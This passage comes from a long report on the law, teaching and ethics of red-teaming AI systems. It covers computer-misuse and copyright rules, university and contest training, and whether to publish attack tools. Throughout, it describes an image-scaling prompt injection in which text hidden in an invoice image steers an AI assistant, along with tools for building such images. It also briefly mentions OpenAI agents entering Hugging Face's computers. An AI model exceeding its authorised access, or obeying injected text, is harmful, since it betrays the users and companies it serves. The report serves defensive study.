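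Such a rule is easier to plan around than a general public-interest defence, because the researcher can check the conditions before starting. It is also easier to fail, because someone who reports a flaw promptly but forgets to delete a log file on the eleventh day has broken a condition, even if no one was hurt.

### Getting round a technical protection

Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, also forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so a researcher looking for a flaw can break this rule without copying anything or entering anyone else's computer. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which exemptions to grant, after the Copyright Office reviews requests and makes recommendations.

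In the 2024 round, the Copyright Office considered an exemption to give more protection to researchers studying bias and trustworthiness in generative AI. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, supported the proposal and reported that Senator Mark Warner and the computer-crime section of the Justice Department, which prosecutes these crimes, had also endorsed it.

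The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, had concluded that the obstacles came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The Register accepted that the research mattered and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help.

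The account suspensions that Longpre and colleagues describe are consistent with that conclusion. Klyman and colleagues had also warned that an exemption would not be enough, because researchers could still face CFAA claims. The refusal may have harmed AI researchers less than it first appears, but it left them without a clear answer about which tests section 1201 covers.

Using a hostile invoice probably doesn't break section 1201 in most cases. The content filter protects the company's records and the assistant's behaviour, and getting a sentence past it doesn't normally give access to a copyrighted work. This is less certain if the researcher makes the assistant reveal its confidential setup instructions, since those could be copyrighted.

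An older exemption for good-faith security research is still in force. It covers software on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a system whose owner or operator has authorised the work. Someone could use it to examine the image-resizing software on their own phone, but not to probe a stranger's assistant. These exemptions last three years, so the next round is due to finish in October 2027.

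The exemptions also cover only the act of circumvention. Section 1201 bans supplying tools designed primarily for circumvention, and the three-yearly process can't lift that ban. A researcher may therefore be allowed to circumvent a protection but not to give others the program that does it.

### Making and sharing attack tools

Most countries' rules on hacking tools have to cover programs that are equally useful to attackers and defenders. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, tries to separate criminal from legitimate conduct with conditions on both the tool and the person. Article 6 requires member countries to criminalise making, selling, obtaining for use or distributing a program if it is designed or adapted primarily to commit certain computer offences and the person acts without right and intends someone to use it for such an offence.

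The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could rarely prove that a tool was designed that way. They also rejected covering every tool that could serve a crime, because that would include ordinary software. Article 6 imposes no liability where the purpose isn't criminal, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

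A program that generates hostile test invoices would therefore be lawful under Article 6 when a red team builds it to test its client. But it could become part of an offence if somebody adapts it to attack a particular company and sells it for that use.

The UK rule is broader. Section 3A, in the official text headed *Computer misuse offences*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending it to be used for a computer offence. Even without that intention, it is an offence to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. The maximum sentence is two years.

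An article includes "any program or data held in electronic form", so a single hostile picture can count. The section can apply to a tool that wasn't designed mainly for crime, and it has no separate exception for authorised testing. A red team that makes hostile invoices for a client is still legally safe in principle, because attacking a system with its owner's consent isn't the kind of offence the section refers to. Its position is harder to defend if it publishes the invoice generator for anyone to download.

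Suppose a program's author intends only to help defenders but expects one downloader in a thousand to attack a stranger. With 10,000 downloads, the author would expect about ten attackers. A prosecutor could argue that the author believed the program was likely to be used in an offence, while the defence could reply that no particular copy was likely to be. The section doesn't specify whether the likelihood should be judged for each copy or for all copies together.

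The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most criminal cases in England and Wales, asks prosecutors to consider whether an article was made deliberately and solely for crime, whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes, and whether sellers offer it through legitimate channels. These factors make prosecution over an established security tool unlikely. They are less help to someone who writes a new tool, because it has no users yet.

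The Earl of Erroll raised this objection in a January 2025 parliamentary debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He recalled that members had gone along with the tool offence because otherwise they could do nothing about freely available hacking tools. He said the result was that "there is no defence against being a good guy".

Germany reached a narrower rule through its courts. Section 202c of the Criminal Code, added in 2007, punishes anyone who prepares certain data offences by making, obtaining or distributing a computer program whose purpose is to commit them. Security professionals feared that this would cover their ordinary tools, and a security company's manager, a university teacher and a computer user took complaints to the Federal Constitutional Court.

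The court declined to hear the complaints in May 2009 because it thought the complainants were not at risk. It read "purpose" to mean that someone must have developed or modified the program intending to use it for an offence, and that this intention must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or its maker's advertising. A program that is merely suitable for an attack doesn't qualify. Even someone who uses real malware for an authorised test isn't preparing an offence, because the owner has agreed to the test.

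| Rule | What the tool must be | What the person must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Designed or adapted primarily for an offence | Intends its use in an offence |
| UK section 3A, making | Any article | Intends its use in an offence |
| UK section 3A, supplying | Any article | Intends its use in an offence, or believes that use is likely |
| Germany, section 202c | Made or modified for an offence, with outward signs of that purpose | Is preparing an offence |
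| UN cybercrime convention, Article 11 | Designed or adapted primarily for an offence | Intends its use in an offence |

Someone who publishes a freely available invoice generator would therefore have more reason to worry about the law in the UK than in Germany. The difference shrinks if the download page says the tool can break into any accounts department, because a German court could treat that claim as an outward sign of criminal purpose.

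Article 11 of the United Nations convention against cybercrime closely follows the Budapest text. It likewise covers tools designed primarily for committing offences, requires intent, and makes an exception for authorised testing or protection. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it. Each country must write its own offence, so researchers will have to check whether national laws state the exception clearly or, like section 3A, leave it to be inferred from other wording.

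### Where the law requires testing

European law requires testing the most capable AI models with attacks of this kind. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks.

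The duty applies to the model's provider, so it doesn't normally cover a company that rents the model for its invoice assistant. It also concerns systemic risks. A provider could meet it without testing whether one customer's text filter misses a sentence in a photograph, so the company would have to find that flaw itself.

Article 55 also does not require a provider to let every interested researcher test its model. The Act's documentation rules mention internal and external adversarial testing but let the provider choose who does it. A provider's duty to test its own model does not permit it to enter other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

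## How are attack and defence taught?

AI developers that must test their models, and companies that choose to test their own systems, need people who can both attack and repair a system. Some learn at universities, and others learn through contests, military exercises or commercial training. Some of these formats spend far more time on attack than on repair.

### Laboratories, contests and live exercises

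In a university laboratory, students attack systems that a teacher has set up for the purpose. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a course in which students first build simple applications around language models, then break into deliberately vulnerable ones. A laboratory suits beginners because they can repeat an attack slowly and examine each step.

Courses balance attack and defence differently. The schedule for Northeastern University's *CY 4100* (2025) had two classes on prompt injection and jailbreaking, followed 18 days later by one on defences against them. A project counted for half the grade. In Chalmers' *AISec* (2026), a Swedish course mainly for doctoral students, participants are expected to implement basic safety mechanisms as well as evaluate a system.

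In a capture-the-flag contest, organisers hide short pieces of text, called flags, inside vulnerable systems, and teams score points by finding them. Players learn to spot a weakness from few clues and to keep trying. Many contests award no points for repairs, although in some, each team also defends a system. Pike (2013), in *The "Ethics" of Teaching Ethical Hacking*, writes that some security competitions make students present an ethical dilemma to a panel of professionals.

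Live exercises put defenders under pressure. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn has run one called Locked Shields every year since 2010, usually with a red team attacking and national blue teams defending. The 2022 exercise had 24 teams, with an average of 50 experts each. Finland won for its solid defence and its reports on the situation, so explaining an attack counted as well as stopping it. Few universities could stage anything this large, and *Teaching Hands-On Network Security* notes that even classroom versions are difficult to set up and manage.

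People can enter public prize contests without having taken a course. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a contest on indirect prompt injection that opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Gray Swan ran the contest, released new scenarios each week until 2 November and provided closed environments for the attacks. Its site also has beginner challenges and training certificates, and the best performers may be invited to do paid testing work.

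The top competitor on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking AI agents now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, but that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could still become fairly competent without years of experience. However, a prize for breaking a model gives such a student little reason to learn how to repair one.

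In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. It aims to find emerging risks and improve security testing (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). An arrangement like this could let students test real systems with the owner's permission, rather than classroom copies.

### Courses that cover images

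SANS, a company that trains security staff, currently offers a course on attacking AI systems. Its first section has five labs, including one called "Computer Vision: Evasion and Attacks". The other four cover abusing AI assistants, gathering information about a target, prompt injection, and poisoning an assistant's memory. Students also learn how models process input and why a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. The topic list includes multimodal evasion, but none of the five lab titles refers to audio.

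Evasion usually means altering a picture so that a model misreads it, which is a different skill from finding the step where a pipeline reveals a hidden sentence. The May 2026 version of the SANS course also had a section on the components around the model, which covered infrastructure weaknesses and misconfigured APIs. Someone testing an invoice assistant would need both parts.

*CSCI 699* (2026), a graduate seminar at the University of Southern California, covers how to attack and defend models that process both pictures and text. Its first-week reading included work on manipulating how such models rank items.

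### A class exercise on the invoice assistant

A teacher could run the following exercise in four two-hour sessions. Each team of four students gets its own copy of the invoice assistant on a laboratory computer, with an upload page, a shrinking step, a text filter and a small vision model that runs on the same machine. *A game based multiplayer system for cyber security training and awareness* describes a similar setup for ordinary computer security, in which students attacked each other's virtual machines in one part of the laboratory and protected their own in another.

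The teacher invents all the suppliers, invoices and bank details, and disconnects the computers from the internet. The assistant's email tool saves messages to a folder instead of sending them. Before the first session, the teacher checks the isolation by trying to reach an outside website from every copy. Using a local model also means that no outside provider has to agree to the test, but the university still has to authorise the exercise in writing.

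Students may plant only a harmless marker, a nonsense word the teacher chooses. An attack succeeds if the marker appears in a message in the folder. That is enough to prove that a picture can control what the assistant writes, so nobody has to practise stealing data.

Suppose team A attacks team B's copy with 20 hostile invoices containing text that becomes readable only when the image is shrunk, and 12 of them work. Team B adds a filter that rejects pictures with faint lettering. The filter stops all 20 files but also rejects 9 of 50 ordinary invoices, mostly photographs of faded receipts. When team A learns about the filter and switches to darker lettering, 7 of its 20 new files work.

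Team B then removes the filter, changes the shrinking step to averaging, and limits the assistant's emails to a template with blanks for the supplier's name and order number. Team A can sometimes get the marker into the order-number blank.

| Team B's copy | Original hostile files that worked | Adapted files that worked | Ordinary invoices rejected or left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 12 of 20 | Not tried | 0 of 50 |
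| Filter for faint lettering | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 9 of 50 |
| Averaging and a fixed form | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 50 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the teams should attack twice. After the first round, the filter looks perfect unless someone counts the rejected invoices. Team B could close the remaining gap by accepting only order numbers the company has issued. In the last two sessions the teams swap roles, so team A has to repair its own copy while team B attacks it.

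The teacher might give 20 marks out of 100 for the break, 40 for the repair and 40 for the report. If the break earned most of the marks, students would spend their time polishing attacks. The repair mark should depend on how well the repair handles both the adapted attacks and the ordinary invoices.

A good report lets another team understand the flaw and apply the repair, and it doesn't overstate the results. Even if the 20 files were independent, a result of 0 out of 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 14%. The class's percentages also don't apply to commercial products, because a small local model may be worse than a larger one at reading faint text, or more likely to follow it.

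### Do defenders need to learn attacks?

People who build a system tend to test whether it works for users who cooperate. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) studies chatbots built by educators, comparing the educators' tests with what users later typed. The tests covered 91% of the kinds of use that the educators wanted, but only 26% of the adversarial kinds, such as getting the chatbot to ghostwrite an assignment. The educators had written rules against misuse but hadn't tried to break them. The paper recommends teaching educators to run one test conversation for each kind of misuse seen in earlier classes.

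That study shows a gap in testing, but it does not show that a course on attacks closes it. Some evidence on the value of such courses comes from ordinary computer security. *Incorporating Hacking Projects in Computer and Information Security Education* (Alashwali, 2014) cites a 2010 comparison by Mink and Greifeneder in which students taught through attacks showed better understanding in tests than students taught through defence. In Alashwali's course at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, students carried out attacks such as cracking a wireless network's password, and 29 of the 37 who answered said the project helped them understand security principles.

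Pike asked 206 security professionals whether universities should teach ethical hacking, and all of them said yes. Pike met these professionals at security conferences, so the unanimous answer isn't surprising.

The objection to teaching attacks is that some students will use the skills on people who never agreed to it. Pike separates the danger to society from the danger to the students, who may not realise how serious the consequences are. A student who sends a hostile picture to a stranger's AI assistant as a joke could be committing a crime even if it does little damage.

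### What students did afterwards

In *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, Hynninen (2023) argues that the claims that hacking courses turn students into criminals are mostly anecdotal. However, some records of what students did exist, and they are not reassuring.

*Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011) describes teaching students an attack that tricks computers on a local network into sending their traffic to the wrong machine. Students practised on an isolated network, and their overall performance improved. But each time a class practised the attack, the number of malicious packets coming from students' laptops on the university's real network rose considerably. The timing strongly suggests that the class contributed to the rise, but the count doesn't show how many students were responsible, because one laptop can send thousands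 of packets.

Trabelsi and Ibrahim (2013), in *A Hands-on Approach for Teaching Denial of Service Attacks*, studied lessons on attacks that overload a system. According to Alashwali, about 85% of their students said they had tried the attack outside the isolated laboratory, and the university's detection system recorded more such attacks each semester after the lesson. Some of the 85% may have attacked only their own equipment, such as a home router.

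In *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, Trabelsi, McCoey and Wang also used network logs and student surveys, and found a potentially high risk of improper and illegal use. They still strongly recommend teaching attacks, provided that ethics is taught alongside them. Trabelsi worked on all three studies, so their findings are not independent.

Some students would break into systems without any course. ITPro's *Fifth of uni students admit hacking* reports an older survey of 1,000 students in England, run by the security company Tufin Technologies. Over a fifth said they had hacked into an IT system, and 60% of those had done so before they turned 18. To measure how much a course adds, researchers would have to compare its students with similar students who hadn't taken it.

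Alashwali's anonymous survey looks more encouraging. Of 39 students, 30 disagreed that they might use their new skills to cause damage or loss, four were neutral and five agreed. But the question covered only intentions, and only deliberate harm such as stealing passwords. A student who planned to try an attack on a flatmate's laptop out of curiosity could truthfully have disagreed. All 39 were women at one university, so the results may not apply to other classes.

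Hynninen read 110 reflections that students wrote at the end of a course taught mainly through attacks, and found that most gave an ethically sound account of what they had learned. The students were writing for their teacher and could count the reflection towards the course, so they had a reason to sound responsible. Trabelsi's network records are better evidence because they show behaviour.

No study appears to have tracked what students did after a course on attacking AI. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) comes closest. Students inspected three add-ons for AI agents, each with harmless code but risky instructions or settings, and decided whether to approve them. They then ran a security scanner and could revise their decisions. Only 11 of the 22 students completed the surveys both before and after the activity. Their confidence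 rose on all four questions, but this does not show whether their skill or conduct changed.

Trabelsi's method would also be hard to repeat for AI attacks. A university can detect malicious packets on its own network, but a malicious image sent to a chatbot over an encrypted connection looks like any other upload. Researchers would have to rely on follow-up surveys or get records from AI providers.

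### What each safeguard can prevent

Signed rules mainly prevent misuse by students who don't know the limits. Alashwali's students signed a pledge to attack only systems and accounts they owned or had permission to use, and attended a short presentation on Saudi cybercrime law. A pledge also gives the university grounds for discipline, but it won't stop students who don't expect to be caught. When Alashwali asked 38 students what would keep them from attacking real systems, 18 chose fear of the law, while 35 chose religious reasons and 31 chose ethical ones.

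Ethics teaching can reach students who know the rules but haven't thought about who gets hurt. Hynninen added questions about lawful and unlawful uses to the exercises, and thought they may have led students to comment more on ethics in their final reflections. Those students may not behave differently, though. The most common recommendation from the professionals Pike interviewed was to form groups of fellow students who disapprove of illegal hacking. This is plausible because people care what their friends think, but Pike proposed it without testing it.

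Isolation prevents accidents during the exercise, but it did not prevent the misuse that Trabelsi recorded, which happened on a different network. *Virtualization based ethical educational platform* describes a virtual laboratory for practising attacks safely, where more students completed the exercises than in a physical one. That is a good reason to use it, but students can still repeat the attacks at home.

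A teacher who is watching can step in when a student starts attacking the wrong system. Alashwali required progress presentations during the semester, which extended supervision to work outside the laboratory. Gray Swan requires a person to direct each AI agent in its contest. It bars people from that contest and later ones if they ignore an agent's misbehaviour, but this penalises only those who want to compete again.

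Like the isolated network, the nonsense word in the invoice exercise prevents harm only during the class. A student who has learned to get it past a filter could replace it at home with a real command and upload the file to a stranger's assistant.

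## Does publishing attack tools help defenders more than attackers?

A student who wants to try the invoice attack on a stranger doesn't need to keep the course software, because other people publish free programs that do similar work. With its 2025 findings, Trail of Bits released Anamorpher, which makes images for image-scaling attacks. *ST3GG*, by a developer known as elder-plinius, hides data in images, audio, documents and other files, and can also search files for hidden data.

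The case for publishing such tools usually rests on three premises:

1. Defenders have to reproduce an attack to find out whether their own system stops it.
2. Attackers would find the attack anyway, so publication teaches them little.
3. Publicity makes vendors and system owners repair flaws they would otherwise leave alone.

Even if all three are true, attackers could still gain more than defenders. Litvak (*VB2020*, 2020) wrote that security professionals had debated this for years with very little evidence for either view.

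### Does a defender need the tool?

A blue team that has switched to averaging when it shrinks images will want to check that the repair works. Trail of Bits found that image libraries implement the same shrinking method differently, so an attacker has to fit each image to the target's software. Attack images made for other software may therefore all fail, which would make the repair look better than it is. With a generator, the team can make attack images for its own pipeline, confirm that they work with the repair turned off, and then adapt them to try to get past the repair.

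Defenders need attack tools less for fixing a system than for testing it. A company can limit the size of uploads, or require a clerk to approve emails to new addresses, without making a hostile image. Understanding the attack helps, but a written explanation is enough for that.

How much attack knowledge helps defenders also depends on the field. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the example of a uranium centrifuge design, which would help a country build a bomb but wouldn't help anyone build a better bunker. The case for openness is much stronger for image-scaling attacks, because explaining how the attack works points directly to a fix.

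### Would attackers have found the attack anyway?

Some attackers know about a flaw before the public does. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 software flaws for which the first evidence of real attacks appeared in the first half of 2026. In 23% of cases, attackers were using the flaw on or before the day it entered the public catalogue, so they can't have learned about it from that entry. The other 77% are harder to interpret, because those attackers may have learned from the publication, studied the patch, or found the flaw themselves.

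The image-scaling attack had been public since 2019, so a skilled attacker had six years to build a tool before Trail of Bits released Anamorpher. But many would-be attackers aren't that skilled. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who can use knowledge they couldn't have discovered themselves, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". A ready-made tool extends that zone to people with much less skill. An attacker working from the early papers has to turn the mathematics into working software, whereas Anamorpher has a visual interface for making the attack images.

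An attacker using the tool must still work out which shrinking method each product uses, as Trail of Bits did before its own attacks. The attack also works only if the assistant obeys the sentence that appears after shrinking. Both requirements keep out some beginners, though fewer than the mathematics did.

Researchers sometimes defend a release by arguing that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument, and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise ten teams could each publish because they expect the other nine to. Shevlane and Dafoe also set aside the argument that a publication adds little to earlier work. Their position seems too strict for an attack already six years old, since withholding a new paper can't withdraw the old ones. It is more persuasive for a new, easy-to-use tool, which may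 add a lot even when the idea is old.

### What attackers did with older tools

Nobody appears to have measured how often criminals use Anamorpher or ST3GG, so the best comparison is with older tools for breaking into ordinary computers and networks. The comparison is rough because those tools had years to spread and criminals already knew how to make money from break-ins.

Metasploit is a free collection of ready-made attacks, and Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for testing company networks. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reported an older count of servers that attackers used to control computers they had broken into. The count found Cobalt Strike on 1,441 servers and Metasploit on 1,122, together a quarter of the total. The researchers thought graphical interfaces and thorough documentation made such tools easier for inexperienced attackers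 to use. Well-known tools are easier to recognise, so the count may overstate their share.

The UK's National Crime Agency reported in July 2024 that criminals had used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike since the mid-2010s, including in attacks with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It said criminals needed little skill or money because the legal version comes with tools, free training guides and videos. In one week in June 2024, after two and a half years of preparation, the agency and its partners acted against 690 instances of the software in 27 countries and took down 593. However, a criminal who still has the software can rent another server.

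Cobalt Strike's owner sells it under licence, so its history is more useful as evidence about leaks than about free release. Restricting sales did not keep criminals from getting the program, and it may have kept some defenders from getting it. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) quotes a complaint that an earlier owner's rules made it harder for security companies to buy a licence.

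Free tools have spread among attackers too. Intezer's *Turning open source against malware* (2020) describes a steady rise in references to open-source attack tools across thousands of reports on attackers going back to 2015. Less skilled groups used the tools to do things they couldn't program themselves, and advanced groups used them to save effort for other work. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), Litvak, who worked at Intezer, collected data on 129 such tools, found pieces of their code inside malware, and used the copied code to write rules for detecting that malware. Attackers who reuse public code therefore save time, but their malware may be easier to detect.

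These studies show that attackers use public tools, but not how many attacks would have happened without them. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) comes closer to answering this by comparing attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks started earlier, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks didn't change.

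The unchanged total gives some support to the case for publication, but the same number of attacks can do more damage if they come early, before owners have made repairs. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a greater effect when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers choose to strike when defenders are busy.

Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count.

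### Does publicity get flaws repaired?

The best-known case in favour is SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released in April 1995. It could scan any computer on the internet and list its security holes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995), Farmer expected many systems to "get hammered" and thought administrators would close the holes they had ignored only under that threat. Mike Higgins, who led a group of emergency security teams, compared the release to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old". He and others asked Farmer to give the program only to people who would use it responsibly, but Farmer refused. The hacker Kevin Mitnick had already stolen an early copy.

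The announcement of SATAN alone prompted some people to act. Three weeks before the release, Roed (1995), writing from a US military address, asked a security mailing list for fixes that would keep SATAN's users out. The computer maker Silicon Graphics, which had just fired Farmer over the planned release, published a security advisory the day SATAN came out, urging customers to act on it as soon as possible (Silicon Graphics, 1995). Ten years later, Route Fifty's *Dan Farmer* (2005) credited the program with making administrators think about network security. None of this shows how many computers administrators repaired because of SATAN, or how many attackers used it to break in.

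SATAN was a favourable case for release because fixes already existed for the flaws it looked for. The Independent reported that these flaws were all public already, though few administrators knew where to find the information, and that SATAN included instructions for fixing each one. An administrator who ran it could therefore start closing holes the same day. Christopher Klaus argued in a March 1995 newsgroup post that SATAN shouldn't be controversial, since a similar scanner had been on the internet for two years.

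The people who maintain open-source software may now find it harder to respond. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, gives companies and open-source projects access to an AI model that finds software flaws. In an early update, Anthropic said it had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source projects, of which maintainers had fixed 75. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* adds that serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

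The gap between findings and fixes has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November but marked only 15 more as fixed, bringing the totals to 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Most of those findings had not reached a maintainer, so it is fairer to compare fixes with reported flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but that were not marked as fixed, which means about 4% of reported flaws had been marked as fixed.

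That share probably understates the benefit because, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, the public record leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Some reports also don't need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

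Attackers will also never use most of these flaws. Garrity found that the number of flaws with first evidence of attacks in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published in that period. The number published had risen 45% from the previous six months, while the number newly exploited had risen 10%. Garrity warns that evidence of attacks can take months or years to appear, so the count of exploited flaws may still rise among the newest ones.

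Attackers often don't use a published attack program, even when it works. VulnCheck (2026) found more than 14,000 attack programs for over 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, although much of the AI-written code was fake or didn't work. By the end of the year, attackers had exploited roughly 480 of that year's flaws, about 1%. Even if all of those had an attack program, fewer than one in twenty of the flaws with a program had recorded attacks. Releasing a tool therefore doesn't make widespread attacks inevitable. But these records cover ordinary software, and the true rate for multimodal attacks could be higher because a company may never notice that an invoice tricked its AI assistant.

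Publicity also works badly when the vendor doesn't accept that there is anything to repair, as happened when FireTail reported invisible text to Google.

### When disclosure favours defence

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) contrasts the computer scientists' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the military slogan "loose lips sink ships". The two can't both always be right, so Swire sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

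| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Publication is clearly better in the open-source case, and secrecy is clearly better in the military case. A new image-attack generator probably belongs in the information-sharing category, where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders, and the owner would ideally tell only defenders.

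Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and poorly against attackers who can easily try again and learn from each failure. Many computer defences face such repeated attacks. In a mailing-list exchange about the paper, Aitel (2004) argued that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true of a program on someone else's computer, to which the attacker may not have continuous access.

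Both descriptions fit the invoice assistant. Keeping the choice of model secret helps only somewhat, because a supplier can practise on similar models. But the company's upload settings and approval rules are on its own servers, and a supplier who never gets a reply learns little from each attempt. The company can reasonably keep those settings and rules private, provided it doesn't rely on their secrecy alone.

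In Swire's model, disclosure also helps more when many outsiders need the information and nobody can limit it to the friendly ones or order them to install the fix. Thousands of companies have built their own document pipelines, and no one has a list of them, so a public announcement may be the only way to warn them all.

A warning is useful only if the people who receive it can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore ask whether a good fix exists and how easily it spreads. Software flaws usually have good fixes that spread easily, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. They contrast this with a flaw in master-key systems, published by a researcher in 2003, that let anyone with one ordinary key work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building.

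They tentatively conclude that publishing a significant share of AI research will do more harm than good, and that this will happen more often than in computer security. Many AI attacks exploit social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

Some weaknesses in a multimodal pipeline are easier to fix than others. Google can change how Gemini shrinks images for all users at once, and a company can change its own shrinking step in an afternoon. The model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads is harder to fix, because removing it would take a different design. A published tool is easier to justify if it exposes a flawed shrinking step than if its only use is to make the model more likely to follow those instructions.

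Suppose 1,000 companies have the same flaw, and a new tool raises the number of people able to exploit it from five to 20. A crude measure of exposure is the number of capable attackers multiplied by the number of companies that haven't fixed the flaw. By that measure, the tool's release would have to lead 750 companies to fix the flaw to keep exposure from rising.

| | Capable attackers | Unrepaired companies | Exposure |
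|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Tool published, first day | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Tool published, after 900 repairs | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Advice only, after 500 repairs | 5 | 500 | 2,500 |

Exposure quadruples on the first day and falls below its old level only after more than 750 companies have made the repair. In the end, the tool reduces exposure slightly more than advice that persuades 500 companies to make the repair. But if advice alone would have persuaded more than 600, the tool leaves companies more exposed than advice would have. The numbers are invented, and real attackers and companies vary, but judging the tool still requires comparing its results with the repairs that would have happened without it.

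### Two releases

Trail of Bits published its finding, its Anamorpher tool and its advice on defence together. Several things favour that decision. The attack was already public, defenders could immediately apply the recommended limits on upload size and sensitive actions, and Trail of Bits believed that the flaw extended far beyond the products it had tested. Anamorpher also lets users see how a picture will look after shrinking, which helps blue teams that have never checked this.

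The timing is harder to judge because Trail of Bits doesn't mention in its announcement whether it told Google and Genspark first, or whether either company changed anything. The release did their users little harm if the companies had months of warning, but if they had none, anyone could download the tool while the demonstrated attacks still worked. Publishing the finding and the advice looks justified either way, but publishing the generator on the same day is justified only if the companies had already had a fair chance to respond.

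ST3GG is much broader, with over 100 ways of hiding data. Its developer describes it as a "dual-use toolkit" and says it is for authorised security research, hacking contests, forensics education and privacy research. Red teams can use it to test whether a company notices data leaving in ordinary-looking files. Privacy research is different from the other purposes because a journalist who hides a message from a hostile government wants it to stay hidden from everyone but the recipient.

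The claim that ST3GG helps defenders depends largely on its detector, which the developer advertises with the slogan "See everything. Miss nothing." In April 2026, Failure First, an AI safety research project, tested the detector on text that ST3GG had altered in six ways. The detector missed three of the six and raised no false alarm on one clean text.

The test was small, and we can learn almost nothing about false alarms from one clean text. The three misses are more informative, because an attacker can run the detector first and pick a method it doesn't catch. The developer has since updated ST3GG, including by adding example files, so the detector may have improved.

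A company can also protect itself against many of the text methods by cleaning the text, without detecting anything. On present evidence, ST3GG is more useful to a red team than to a blue team that relies on ST3GG's detector. Many of its methods were already well known, so the harm it adds may be small. But it combines over 100 methods in one free program, and older tools helped novices by offering the same kind of convenience.

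### Releasing less, or releasing it later

Researchers can choose how much to publish, from the idea alone to detailed results, code or an easy-to-use tool, and each helps a different group. Shevlane and Dafoe note that code matters most to less capable people, because skilled ones can often rebuild it from the paper. Withholding code therefore hinders weak attackers, but also small companies without a security team.

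In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed time, often 90 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the example of a flaw that Anthropic's model found in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw would let an attacker run a convincing fake bank website. In May 2026 a patch was available, but Anthropic was still withholding the technical details, which gave device owners time to install the patch.

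This works well when one maker controls the repair, as Google does for Gemini's shrinking step. It works less well when a flaw is spread across thousands of private pipelines, or when the maker has more reports than it can handle. Garrity noted in July 2026 that more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed their disclosure deadlines without an update to the public record. A researcher in that position must either publish an unrepaired flaw or keep waiting while users remain uninformed. Makers won't completely fix the general problem of hidden commands in 90 days, so the deadline is useful mainly for giving them time to limit what a fooled assistant can do.

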